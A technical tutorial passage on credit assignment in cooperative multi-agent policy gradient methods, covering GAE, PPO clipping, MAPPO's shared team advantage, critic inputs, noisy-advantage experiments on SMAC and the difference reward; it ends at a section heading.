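# Shared and agent-specific advantages in cooperative multi-agent policy gradient methods

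## Cooperative agents, a common reward and the policy gradient

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error to act as a team, with a single reward for the whole team. An agent is anything that picks its own actions, such as a robot, a single joint of a robot, a vehicle or a unit in a game. In policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms for this kind of training, each agent follows a policy, usually a neural network that turns the agent's observations into probabilities over its possible actions. Training adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good consequences become more probable.

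Suppose three units in a simulated battle all receive the same reward when the fighting ends, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and nothing before that. If two of them fire at a sensible target throughout and the third stands still at a bad moment, but the team still wins, all three receive +1. This raises the question of whether every agent should learn from the same number or from its own. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) created a similar case in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*. They added a 5% chance that one unit in a three-unit battle would stop, to see which training signals would single out the idle unit.

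Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent contributed what. The term has an older sense in single-agent learning, where the difficulty is that the reward arrives long after the action that earned it. The battle involves both problems. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) gives a warehouse example in which agents A, B and C carry a fridge together, D does nothing, and all four share the reward. D deserves no credit, but A's credit is harder to define. If the fridge needs three carriers, A's lifting is worth nothing without B and C, so "A's own contribution" has no single obvious meaning.

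### The formal model

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the world is in some state $s$. Each of the $n$ agents receives an observation $o_i$, which usually covers only part of the state, and picks an action $a_i$. The state and the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine the reward $r$ and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. All agents share the same reward, which makes the problem cooperative but also creates the credit assignment problem.

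One observation rarely reveals the state, so agents generally do better when they remember their past observations and actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies using the history, though many papers write $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$. Here $o_i$ stands for the history wherever memory matters. The agents choose independently given what each has observed, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Dividing the information among agents makes the problem much harder. Finding an optimal solution takes polynomial time in a fully observed single-agent problem, while a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which in practice means doubly exponential time in the worst case.

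Most methods ease this with centralised training and decentralised execution (CTDE). Training usually happens in a simulator, where the algorithm can see the full state and every agent's action. The trained agents then act on their own observations alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as a design principle covering many algorithms. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined it, and he counts any method that uses information during training that the agents will lack later. Policy gradient methods mostly use that information in a centralised critic, a value network needed only for training. The critic estimates the value of the agents' current decentralised policies, and a central controller with all the information might do better.

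### Values, the joint advantage and the gradient

The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of future team rewards, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. Three quantities follow from it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a}], \qquad A(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - V(s).$$

$V$ is the expected return when the team follows its current policies from $s$ onwards. $Q$ is the expected return when the team first takes the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in $s$ and then follows those policies. The joint advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better or worse that joint action is than the team's average behaviour in that state.

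Without discounting, $V(s)$ in the battle is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If the team wins 60% of battles from some position, $V(s) = 0.2$. If the joint action (fire, fire, stop) lowers the chance of winning to 50%, then $Q = 0$ and $A = -0.2$. This advantage is for the three actions taken together, so it doesn't distinguish the two good actions from the bad one.

Writing values as functions of the state is a simplification. Amato conditions them on the joint history, because the agents act on it, and warns that a critic that uses the state instead can bias the gradient. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that every agent observes the state. Zhao and Xie make this assumption, as do Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*.

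The multi-agent policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which agent $i$ should change its weights $\theta_i$ to raise the team's expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q(s,\mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \,\big].$$

(The exact version also weights later steps by $\gamma^t$, which common implementations ignore.) The second factor is the change in weights that makes the chosen action $a_i$ more probable, and $Q$ sets the size and sign of the step. Only agent $i$'s own policy appears after the gradient sign, because the joint probability is a product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum in which only one term contains $\theta_i$. But $Q$ depends on every agent's action, so a unit that fired well while a teammate blundered gets a low $Q$. As Kuba and colleagues point out, an agent cannot tell whether an improved outcome came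 from its own change of behaviour or from someone else's actions. As a result, the variance of the policy gradient grows with the number of agents, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) had already noted in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*.

Many implementations use parameter sharing, where all agents use the same network and differ only in the inputs they give it. The gradient for the common weights $\theta$ is then the sum of the agents' terms, $\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)]$. If two units fire and one stops, all three terms contribute to the update of the same weights, and each is multiplied by the same $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$.

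Subtracting a baseline removes some of the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a state has two actions, with values 100 and 101. Without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever action the agent sampled, with a weight of about 100, and the small difference between the actions shows only after many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, the weights become −0.5 for the worse action and +0.5 for the better one, so every sample shifts the policy toward the better action. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as it does not depend on the agent's own action.

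The usual baseline is $V(s)$, which turns $Q$ into the advantage. In the single-agent case, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the variance with the exact advantage as almost the lowest possible. In a team, the baseline for agent $i$ may depend on the other agents' actions as well as the state, and agents can have different baselines. Agent-specific advantages, such as the counterfactual advantage, use this freedom.

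### Generalised advantage estimation

Nobody knows the true advantage in a problem of any size, so algorithms estimate it from sampled play and a learned $V$. The building block is the one-step prediction error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward just received plus the value of where the team landed, minus the value of where it stood. If $V$ is exact, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage on average. A learned $V$ is never exact, and its errors go straight into $\delta_t$. The alternative is to wait for the actual return and subtract $V(s_t)$. Errors in $V$ then do no harm to the expected gradient, but everything that happened later in the episode, most of it unrelated to the action at time $t$, enters as noise.

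Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves only $\delta_t$. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and what remains is the full return minus $V(s_t)$.

In the battle example, let $\gamma = 1$ and suppose the team's value is 0.2 before the unit stops, drops to 0 after it, and rises to 0.3 after the next step, and the team then wins and collects +1. The three errors are −0.2, +0.3 and +0.7. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate for the moment of the stop is −0.2, which is correct if the value network is right. With $\lambda = 1$ it is +0.8, because the team won in the end, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it is about +0.13. An update from one battle can therefore reinforce or discourage the same mistake, depending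 on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is large, only averaging over many battles reveals that the stop was a mistake.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because more data can compensate for variance, whereas training with a biased gradient can converge to a poor policy however much data is used. A $\gamma$ below 1 biases the estimated gradient of the undiscounted return even when $V$ is perfect, while a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only when $V$ is wrong. In their experiments, the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$. A GAE estimate that uses the team reward and $V(s)$ distributes credit over time but not between agents, since it gives the whole team a single value at each step.

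### Proximal policy optimisation

The policy gradient is an average over the behaviour of the current policies, so strictly speaking, data is out of date after the first update. On-policy methods therefore collect new data each round. Off-policy methods learn from data produced by another policy, typically older versions of the agents, whose experience is stored in a replay buffer. Reusing data can raise sample efficiency, the performance reached for a given number of environment steps. However, the policy that acted differs from the policy that is learning, and the mismatch is larger in a team because every teammate has changed as well. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) point out in *FACMAC* that teammates' stored actions may differ drastically from what those teammates would do now.

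Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) stays close to the on-policy side. It collects a batch, makes several passes over it, throws it away and collects another. To correct for the drift during those passes it uses the importance ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)},$$

which starts at 1 and moves away as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Maximising $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ directly is unstable because, as *KLip-PPO* (2026) recounts, the ratios can grow large. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of a clipped version:

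$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.2 \text{ for example}.$$

If an action has an advantage of +1 and its ratio has already reached 1.3, the expression stays at 1.2 and its gradient no longer raises the action's probability. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio has fallen to 0.7, the expression stays at −0.8 and its gradient no longer lowers the probability. The minimum matters in the remaining cases. For example, if the advantage is −1 and the ratio has risen to 1.3, the expression takes the unclipped value of −1.3, so the gradient still lowers the probability.

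Clipping has a large effect on performance. Schulman and colleagues tested variants on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scoring each task so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on that task. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, lowered by one task on which training ended far below the random policy.

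In the multi-agent version, each agent has a ratio for its own action, and the objective adds up the agents' clipped terms. Kuba and colleagues use the same $\hat{A}(s,\mathbf{a})$ in every term, as does the basic form of MAPPO, the standard multi-agent PPO baseline. Clipping doesn't require a shared advantage, so one can use a separate $\hat{A}_i$ in agent $i$'s term without changing the rest of the objective. Kim and colleagues did this when they compared estimators on the three-unit battle. Such a comparison isolates the advantage signal far better than comparing two whole algorithms.

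### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simulated tasks.

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, introduced, gives each agent one army unit with a limited field of view in a StarCraft II battle against the game's built-in AI, and scores the team by its win rate.
- SMACv2, from Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, draws the unit types and starting positions at random for every battle and gives units their true sight and attack ranges, subject to a minimum attack range.
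- SMAX, part of the software library that Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) present in *JaxMARL*, imitates the battles of both in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors, and does without the StarCraft engine.
- Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which Peng and colleagues introduced, divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents that must make it move.
- MABrax rebuilds five of the Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks on a different physics engine, Brax.
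- The particle environments, which researchers usually credit to Lowe and colleagues, place simple agents in a two-dimensional world where they push themselves around and sometimes communicate; the set in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) has two cooperative and four adversarial tasks.

SMAC offers the win-or-lose reward from the opening example as an option. Its default reward gives the team points for damage and kills, plus a bonus for winning. Rewards therefore arrive sooner, but every agent still receives the same one.

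Ellis and colleagues trained policies on SMAC that could see only the time step and the agent's identity, and on several maps these did as well as normal policies. A high win rate on those maps may therefore reflect only a memorised sequence of moves. On SMACv2, the same kind of policy failed on every map.

Win rates from SMAC and SMAX are not comparable, even where the scenarios share a name. Rutherford and colleagues say that the two are different environments, with different opponents and dynamics. SMAX opponents chase enemies that run away, while SMAC opponents often don't, and Protoss units in SMAX have extra health in place of shields. The returns also differ. SMAX always assigns half of the total to damage and half to winning, whereas in SMAC the damage share grows with team size, so much that random play on the map with 27 marines against 30 gets a return of about 10 out of a possible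 20. Results from Multi-Agent MuJoCo and MABrax are not comparable either. Peng and colleagues warn that even within SMAC, results from different versions of StarCraft II do not always match.

The environment can also change which method looks better. IPPO is a variant of MAPPO in which each agent's value function takes only that agent's observations as input. Ellis and colleagues found that the two performed nearly identically on SMACv2, but Rutherford and colleagues found MAPPO well ahead on SMAX.

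## The shared team advantage in MAPPO

MAPPO combines PPO's clipped objective with a centralised critic. Most later papers compare against the version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021).

### One update, step by step

In the basic form, with a single critic on the global state, a round of training goes like this:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes. At each step every agent samples an action, the environment applies the joint action and returns one reward $r_t$, and the algorithm stores the state, observations, actions, action probabilities and reward.
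2. The critic estimates $V(s_t)$ for every stored step. It trains on standardised targets, so the algorithm first converts its outputs back to the scale of the real returns.
3. From the rewards and these values, the algorithm computes the one-step errors $\delta_t$ and combines them into $\hat{A}_t$ with GAE.
4. It normalises the advantages by subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation.
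5. It makes several passes over the batch. Each pass changes the policy weights $\theta$ to increase

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\big(\rho_{t,i}\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{t,i}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $B$ is the number of steps in the batch and $\rho_{t,i}$ is agent $i$'s importance ratio. A small bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policies, keeps the agents exploring. The same passes fit the critic to the observed returns.

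The agent index $i$ first appears in step 5. All agents share $r_t$ and $V(s_t)$, so they also share $\delta_t$ and the GAE sum. Normalisation shifts and scales that sum identically for every agent. Kim and colleagues ran a test with a unit that sometimes stops, and measured the average advantage of the other units minus that of the idle unit. This gap is necessarily zero when all agents share one GAE estimate.

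Agents with the same advantage still get different updates, because each took its own action and has its own probability ratio. Clipping can therefore stop one agent's update while a teammate's continues. That difference reflects how far each policy has moved since the agents collected the data, not which agent helped the team.

### An idle partner

For example, in a one-step game, agent 1 either works, which earns the team 10, or idles, which earns 0. Agent 2 goes left or right, which has no effect on the reward. Both agents choose each action with probability 1/2, so $V = 5$, and both receive an advantage of +5 when agent 1 works and −5 when it idles.

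Each policy has a single weight, which is the log-odds of working for agent 1 and of going left for agent 2. At even odds, the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action is +½ if agent 1 works or agent 2 goes left, and −½ if the agent takes its other action. Each agent's update is this gradient multiplied by the advantage.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Advantage for both | Update toward "work" | Update toward "left" |
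|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | left | +5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| works | right | +5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| idles | left | −5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| idles | right | −5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Agent 1 gets the correct update every time, because punishing idleness raises the probability of work as much as rewarding work does. Agent 2's updates average to zero, which is correct, but each one is off by 2.5. Averaged over 100 samples, agent 2's update still has a typical error of 0.25, a tenth of agent 1's signal, and over 10,000 samples the typical error falls to 0.025.

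Hu, Hu and Liao (2022), in *Policy Regularization via Noisy Advantage Values for Cooperative Multi-agent Actor-Critic methods*, describe a similar case in which two agents are far apart and only one is responsible for the reward. They argue that such errors can make policies overfit to the advantages sampled in the batch. MAPPO's repeated passes over each batch make this more likely. If agent 2 happened to go left more often when agent 1 was working, every pass makes agent 2 more likely to go left, until clipping stops the change.

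The noise in agent 2's updates comes entirely from agent 1's exploration, so it shrinks as agent 1 learns. Once agent 1 works 90% of the time, $V$ is 9 and the advantages are +1 and −9, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 5. At 99%, the standard deviation is about 1. In this game, agent 2's random drift doesn't affect the team's reward. In a longer task it could reduce the reward, for example if agent 2 has nearly stopped trying one of its actions by the time that action starts to matter.

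### Averaging over teammates

The same thing holds for any number of agents. Write $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. Averaging the joint advantage over those actions, with the teammates following their current policies, gives

$$A_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[A(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[Q(s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] - V(s).$$

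This is agent $i$'s own expected advantage: how much better the team does on average when agent $i$ takes $a_i$ than when it acts as usual. In the example it is +5 for working, −5 for idling, and 0 for left and for right. The term $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$ in agent $i$'s gradient doesn't depend on what the teammates did, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,\mathbf{a})\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A_i(s,a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\big].$$

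With exact values, the shared advantage already gives each agent the right credit on average, although the algorithm never computes each agent's credit separately. Hu and colleagues call this "implicit multi-agent credit".

They add that with many agents a batch can almost never cover all the joint actions. This is true but overstates the problem, because a sample average doesn't have to include every joint action. Its error depends on the number of samples and on how much the advantage varies with the teammates' behaviour, and this variation tends to increase with the size of the team. The bigger practical difficulty is that agents in a long game rarely see exactly the same state twice, so the averaging happens across similar states and works only as well as the networks generalise.

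This kind of credit also depends on what the teammates currently do. In one of Hu and colleagues' test games, two agents each choose from three actions. The team gets 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When both choose uniformly at random, the first action is worth $(8 - 12 - 12)/3 \approx -5.3$ on average to an agent and each of the others −4, so the agents learn to avoid the action they need for the best result. The first action becomes the better choice only when the teammate takes it more than 37.5% of the time. More data doesn't help, because even the noise-free gradient pushes the agents away from the first action. Giving each agent a different baseline doesn't help either, since baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation, and Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in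 *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO is also prone to it.

### How much data, and how often to reuse it

Batch size and data reuse matter a good deal in MAPPO, as we would expect if correct credit emerges only from averaging. Single-agent PPO commonly splits a batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and makes tens of passes. Yu and colleagues found that this works badly with several agents. On SMAC, using the whole batch for each gradient step was best on 22 of 23 maps, while splitting it into four solved none of the maps they selected for the comparison. MAPPO consistently learned a suboptimal policy with 15 passes but did well with 5 or 10. They recommend at most 10 passes on hard tasks and 15 on easy ones. Final performance was poor below some critical batch size, and well above it the extra data was mostly wasted.

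They argue that each agent has to learn while the others' policies are changing, and that with fewer passes those policies change less between batches. Overfitting to chance correlations, as in the idle-partner example, would produce the same pattern, and these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

Clipping matters for similar reasons. Yu and colleagues advise keeping $\epsilon$ below 0.2. At 0.05, learning was slower on several maps, but the final results were consistently high and more stable. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues turned off clipping in IPPO, it did poorly on all six maps they tried. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance, so clipping does more than slow learning.

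Parameter sharing had a larger effect than most of these settings. With a separate policy and critic for each agent, MAPPO's median win rate fell from 89% to 44% on 5m_vs_6m, where five marines fight six, and from 91% to 13% on MMM2, a battle between larger mixed armies. It hardly changed on 1c3s5z, an easy map. A fair comparison between MAPPO and a new advantage estimator therefore requires the same parameter sharing in both methods.

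### Advantages that differ without measuring credit

Many implementations that go by the name MAPPO don't actually give every agent the same advantage. It depends on what the critic takes as input, and Yu and colleagues compared four options on SMAC:

- Concatenated local observations (CL) join all the agents' observations into one long vector. It grows with the team, and it leaves out anything that no agent can see.
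- The environment-provided state (EP) is SMAC's own summary of the battle. It lacks details such as an agent's identity, its available actions and its distances to other units.
- The agent-specific state (AS) adds agent $i$'s observation to the EP state, so the critic gets a different input for each agent.
- The feature-pruned state (FP) is the AS state without the features that appear twice.

CL was ineffective, particularly on maps with many agents. EP did better but still underperformed on the harder maps. AS and FP were both strong, and FP beat AS on only a few maps. The main SMAC results that established MAPPO's reputation use AS and FP. With these inputs, $V_i$ can differ between agents at the same timestep, and so can the advantage.

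Does this difference measure contribution? One can rearrange the GAE sum for agent $i$ to see what goes into it:

$$\hat{A}^i_t = -V_i(t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big[\, r_{t+l} + \gamma(1-\lambda)\,V_i(t+l+1) \,\big].$$

All agents receive the same rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ the later values drop out, so two agents' advantages differ only by the difference between their value estimates before they acted. This difference does not depend on the actions they then take. Suppose that in the idle-partner game the critic correctly estimates a value of 5 for agent 1 but mistakenly estimates 7 for agent 2. The advantages are +5 and +3 when agent 1 works, and −5 and −7 when it idles. Although the two agents' advantages now differ, agent 2's still depends on agent 1's choice and is no more informative about left and right than before.

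For $\lambda$ below 1, agent $i$'s advantage also includes its critic's estimates of later states. With the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights on these estimates add up to about 0.83 over a long episode, which is substantial. An agent's own action can now affect the gap, for example by moving the agent to a position where it sees more enemies and its critic predicts a worse result. But a teammate's action can also affect the gap, and $V_i$ is still a prediction of the whole team's return.

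IPPO takes this furthest. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compute $\delta_t^i = r_t + \gamma V(o_{i,t+1}) - V(o_{i,t})$ with the team reward and a critic whose only input is agent $i$'s recent observations. All agents share the critic's weights. The critic may predict a defeat from the observations of a unit facing three enemies and a win from those of a unit that sees none. If the team wins, the first unit gets the larger advantage because the critic predicted a lower value for it, even if it did nothing useful.

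A critic that maps the global state to one value per agent, $V_1(s), \dots, V_n(s)$, doesn't change this by itself. If every output trains on the team return, they all have the same target, and any differences between them are approximation errors. To measure an agent's contribution, the baseline has to depend on the teammates' actions. Kim and colleagues use a per-agent value that depends on the state and the teammates' actions and averages only over agent $i$'s own action.

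Death masking is one of two further details in Yu and colleagues' implementation that separate the agents' advantages for reasons unrelated to credit. When a unit dies in SMAC, the battle continues and the dead unit still receives the team reward. Dead agents account for only about 20% of the steps on most maps, so the critic gets few such inputs and predicts their values badly. Yu and colleagues replace a dead agent's critic input with zeros plus the agent's identity, so the critic has only one input to fit for each dead agent. This clearly outperformed both keeping the normal state and dropping the steps after death. Dropping those steps would also mean adding all the later reward to the step when the agent dies, and GAE could then no longer reduce the noise in that reward.

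In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, players take turns. The implementation therefore credits each player with the total reward from their own move until just before their next one. These periods overlap but start at different times, so the players' rewards differ.

### Noisy values

AS, FP and IPPO all did much better on hard SMAC maps than a critic that sees the same state for every agent. Hu and colleagues made the advantages differ between agents at random, and their experiment makes it hard to believe that this improvement shows a need for individual credit.

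In the noisy-value version, each agent gets a vector of ten random numbers, which the algorithm appends to the global state before it enters the critic. The critic's estimates then vary from agent to agent, and so do the advantages. In the noisy-advantage version, the critic stays as it was and the algorithm mixes noise directly into the normalised advantage:

$$\hat{A}^i = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A} + \alpha x^i, \qquad x^i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

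with $\alpha$ at 0.05 or 0.06 on most of the hard maps. In the published pseudocode the algorithm draws $x^i$ once, at the start of training. It is then a constant for each agent, and like any other baseline it doesn't change the expected gradient before clipping.

The following are median win rates in per cent. Hu and colleagues copied the figures for MAPPO-FP (MAPPO with the feature-pruned state) and IPPO from the paper by Yu and colleagues.

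| SMAC map | Plain MAPPO | Noisy values | Noisy advantages | MAPPO-FP | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 25 | 89 | 85 | 89 | 87 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56 | 87 | 72 | 84 | 82 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 15 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 |
| corridor | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| MMM2 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 90 | 86 |
| Average of nine hard maps | 64.9 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 88.8 |

Random variation matched or slightly beat the carefully designed agent-specific features. Noise tended to help most on the maps where the critic's estimates varied most between agents. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, plain MAPPO's policies quickly lost their randomness and got stuck, whereas policies trained with noisy values stayed random for longer. Hu and colleagues conclude that the noise acts as a regulariser, much like label smoothing in image classification, and pushes the agents to explore in different directions.

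The true gain may be smaller than the reported one. Hu and colleagues tuned the noise level separately for each map, from a standard deviation of 1 on most maps up to 10 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On MMM2 the best level was zero, so both noisy columns show results for plain MAPPO on that map. The noisy-advantage version was also unstable on some maps. The paper also gives conflicting win rates for plain MAPPO on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, with zero in the text and 56% in the table.

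Hu and colleagues say the noise vector didn't serve as an agent's identity, because the critic can't identify the agent from the vector and the state. This isn't fully convincing for a vector that stays fixed throughout training, because a network could learn which agent it belongs to. However, they got comparable results when they shuffled the vectors among the agents every 100 episodes. Knowing the identity also wouldn't give the critic much to learn, since all the agents receive the same rewards.

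So a large gain over plain MAPPO on SMAC is weak evidence that a method improves credit assignment. The method should also beat a control version of itself in which the advantages differ just as much between agents but carry no information about each agent's contribution. Shuffling the advantages among the agents at each time step is a simple way to build this control. If the control does equally well, the gain came from the variation between agents. The noise level in such a control should be tuned as thoroughly as the method, and the baseline should have agent-specific critic inputs.

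### The record against other methods

Around 2020, many researchers believed that on-policy methods such as PPO wasted too much data to compete in multi-agent tasks. These methods were usually compared with QMIX, an off-policy method that learns a value for each agent and combines them into a team value that never falls when an agent's value rises. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that IPPO could beat QMIX on some hard SMAC maps. IPPO also beat the MAPPO of the time, with win rates of 80% against 0% on corridor and 60% against 9% on 6h_vs_8z. Their own implementation did substantially worse on several hard maps when they gave it a full-state critic.

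A few months later Yu and colleagues reported 100% and 88% for MAPPO on those two maps, using the FP critic and the settings described above. IPPO reached 98% and 84%, so most of the gap between a central and a local critic had disappeared. Their QMIX results were 84% and 9%. In Google Research Football, every agent observes the full state, so the two PPO variants coincide. PPO scored in 88% of attempts in a three-against-one drill, compared with 8% for QMIX. The centralised critic was clearly better only in Hanabi with more players. With two players MAPPO and IPPO averaged 23.9 and 24.0 points out of 25, and with five they averaged 23.0 and 20.8.

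Some of MAPPO's lead over QMIX came from how researchers tuned QMIX. Hu and colleagues' QMIX baseline won 91% of battles on 6h_vs_8z and 100% on the map with 27 marines against 30. Yu and colleagues had measured 39% for QMIX on the latter map. Hu and colleagues' baseline averaged 95.1% over the nine hard maps, about the same as MAPPO with noise.

In newer comparisons, MAPPO is reliable but not always the best method. In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents, such as foraging, warehouse work and cooking. They count MAPPO among the four most consistent, while COMA, which is built on the counterfactual advantage, had one of the lowest overall scores. MAPPO also trained quickly, taking an average of 12 hours on the warehouse tasks, compared with almost two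 days for QMIX.

MAPPO sometimes failed completely in that study. In one kitchen layout it scored 0.3, while MAA2C scored 488. MAA2C is a simpler actor-critic method that also has a centralised critic but lacks PPO's clipping. It also beat MAPPO on all but one of the seven foraging tasks, and on that one both scored zero. Credit assignment can't explain these results, because neither method estimates individual contributions. In a two-player version of Pong with image observations, MAPPO scored 13 and QMIX 200. In the warehouse with four robots on the smallest map, three other methods delivered more than MAPPO, including HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran five seeds and mostly kept default or published settings, so tuning might narrow some of these gaps.

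The choice between central and local critics is still an open question. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces a battle simulator in which units see only a cone in front of them and must turn to aim their attacks. MAPPO and IPPO were both strong in most of its eight scenarios, and IPPO was ahead in three. Lee and colleagues think that whether a central critic helps depends on what the agents can see and what the global state adds, and that in some settings a central critic generalises poorly or gives misleading value estimates.

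## The counterfactual advantage of a single agent

With a shared advantage, each agent's credit emerges only from averaging over many samples. The alternative is to compute credit within each sample by comparing the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had acted differently while its teammates' actions stayed the same. This idea is older than deep reinforcement learning and was first applied to rewards rather than advantages.

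### The difference reward

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) studies large groups of simple learning agents, each of which tries to maximise its own payoff. The designer must choose these payoffs so that a team reward $G$ ends up high. A good payoff must be aligned with $G$, which *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines as meaning that a change that raises an agent's payoff can't lower $G$. It must also be easy to learn from, so it should depend mostly on the agent's own action. Using $G$ itself as every agent's payoff gives perfect alignment, but in a large group it is very hard to learn from because $G$ depends mostly on the other agents' actions.

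Any payoff of the form

$$U_i(\mathbf{a}) = G(\mathbf{a}) - D(\mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

is aligned, whatever the function $D$. If only agent $i$ changes its action, $D$ stays the same, so $U_i$ and $G$ change by equal amounts. This leaves the designer free to pick a $D$ that cancels as much of the teammates' influence as possible. The difference reward uses the team reward with agent $i$'s action replaced by a default action $c_i$:

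$$D_i(\mathbf{a}) = G(\mathbf{a}) - G(c_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Wolpert and Tumer called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. If the default is to do nothing, it is roughly how much the team reward would change if the agent "had never existed", in the words of *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*.

The gain from using the difference reward can be large. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2003) tried to pack 20 items into as few bins as possible, with a separate learning agent choosing the bin for each item. After 200 steps, the items occupied 7.8 bins on average when the agents learned from the team reward, and 3.5 when they used the same learning algorithm with the difference reward.

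### Choosing the default action

Wolpert and Tumer tested what the default should be when "doing nothing" isn't an option or isn't the natural comparison. They used a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which each player decides every week which nights to go to a bar. A night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/c}$ to the team reward, which is highest at $c$ visitors and falls as more come. With $c = 3$, for example, the third visitor increases the reward by about 0.08 and the fifth reduces it by 0.11.

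The experiments compared three defaults: staying at home, attending all seven nights, and an "average" action that spreads the player's visits evenly over the week as fractions of a visit. Players could not choose any of these, but the formula for $G$ still gives a value for each. When players picked one night a week, the average action led the group quickly to the optimum, and staying at home led to a fairly good result. Attending every night worked poorly and caught up only when players had to pick six nights out of seven, which made it almost the same as the average action.

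The ranking of "everything" and "nothing" was reversed in a second problem, where Wolpert and colleagues had agents choose three out of four music formats. A default of all four formats beat a default of none. Both results make sense if a good default is close to what the agent usually does, since choosing three formats is closer to choosing all four than to choosing none. All these defaults are equally well aligned with the team reward, so they differ in how much of the teammates' noise they cancel. Staying at home has a practical advantage in the bar problem, because the player needs to know only the attendance on the nights it went. The other two defaults also require figures for the rest of the week.

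### Averaging over the agent's own actions

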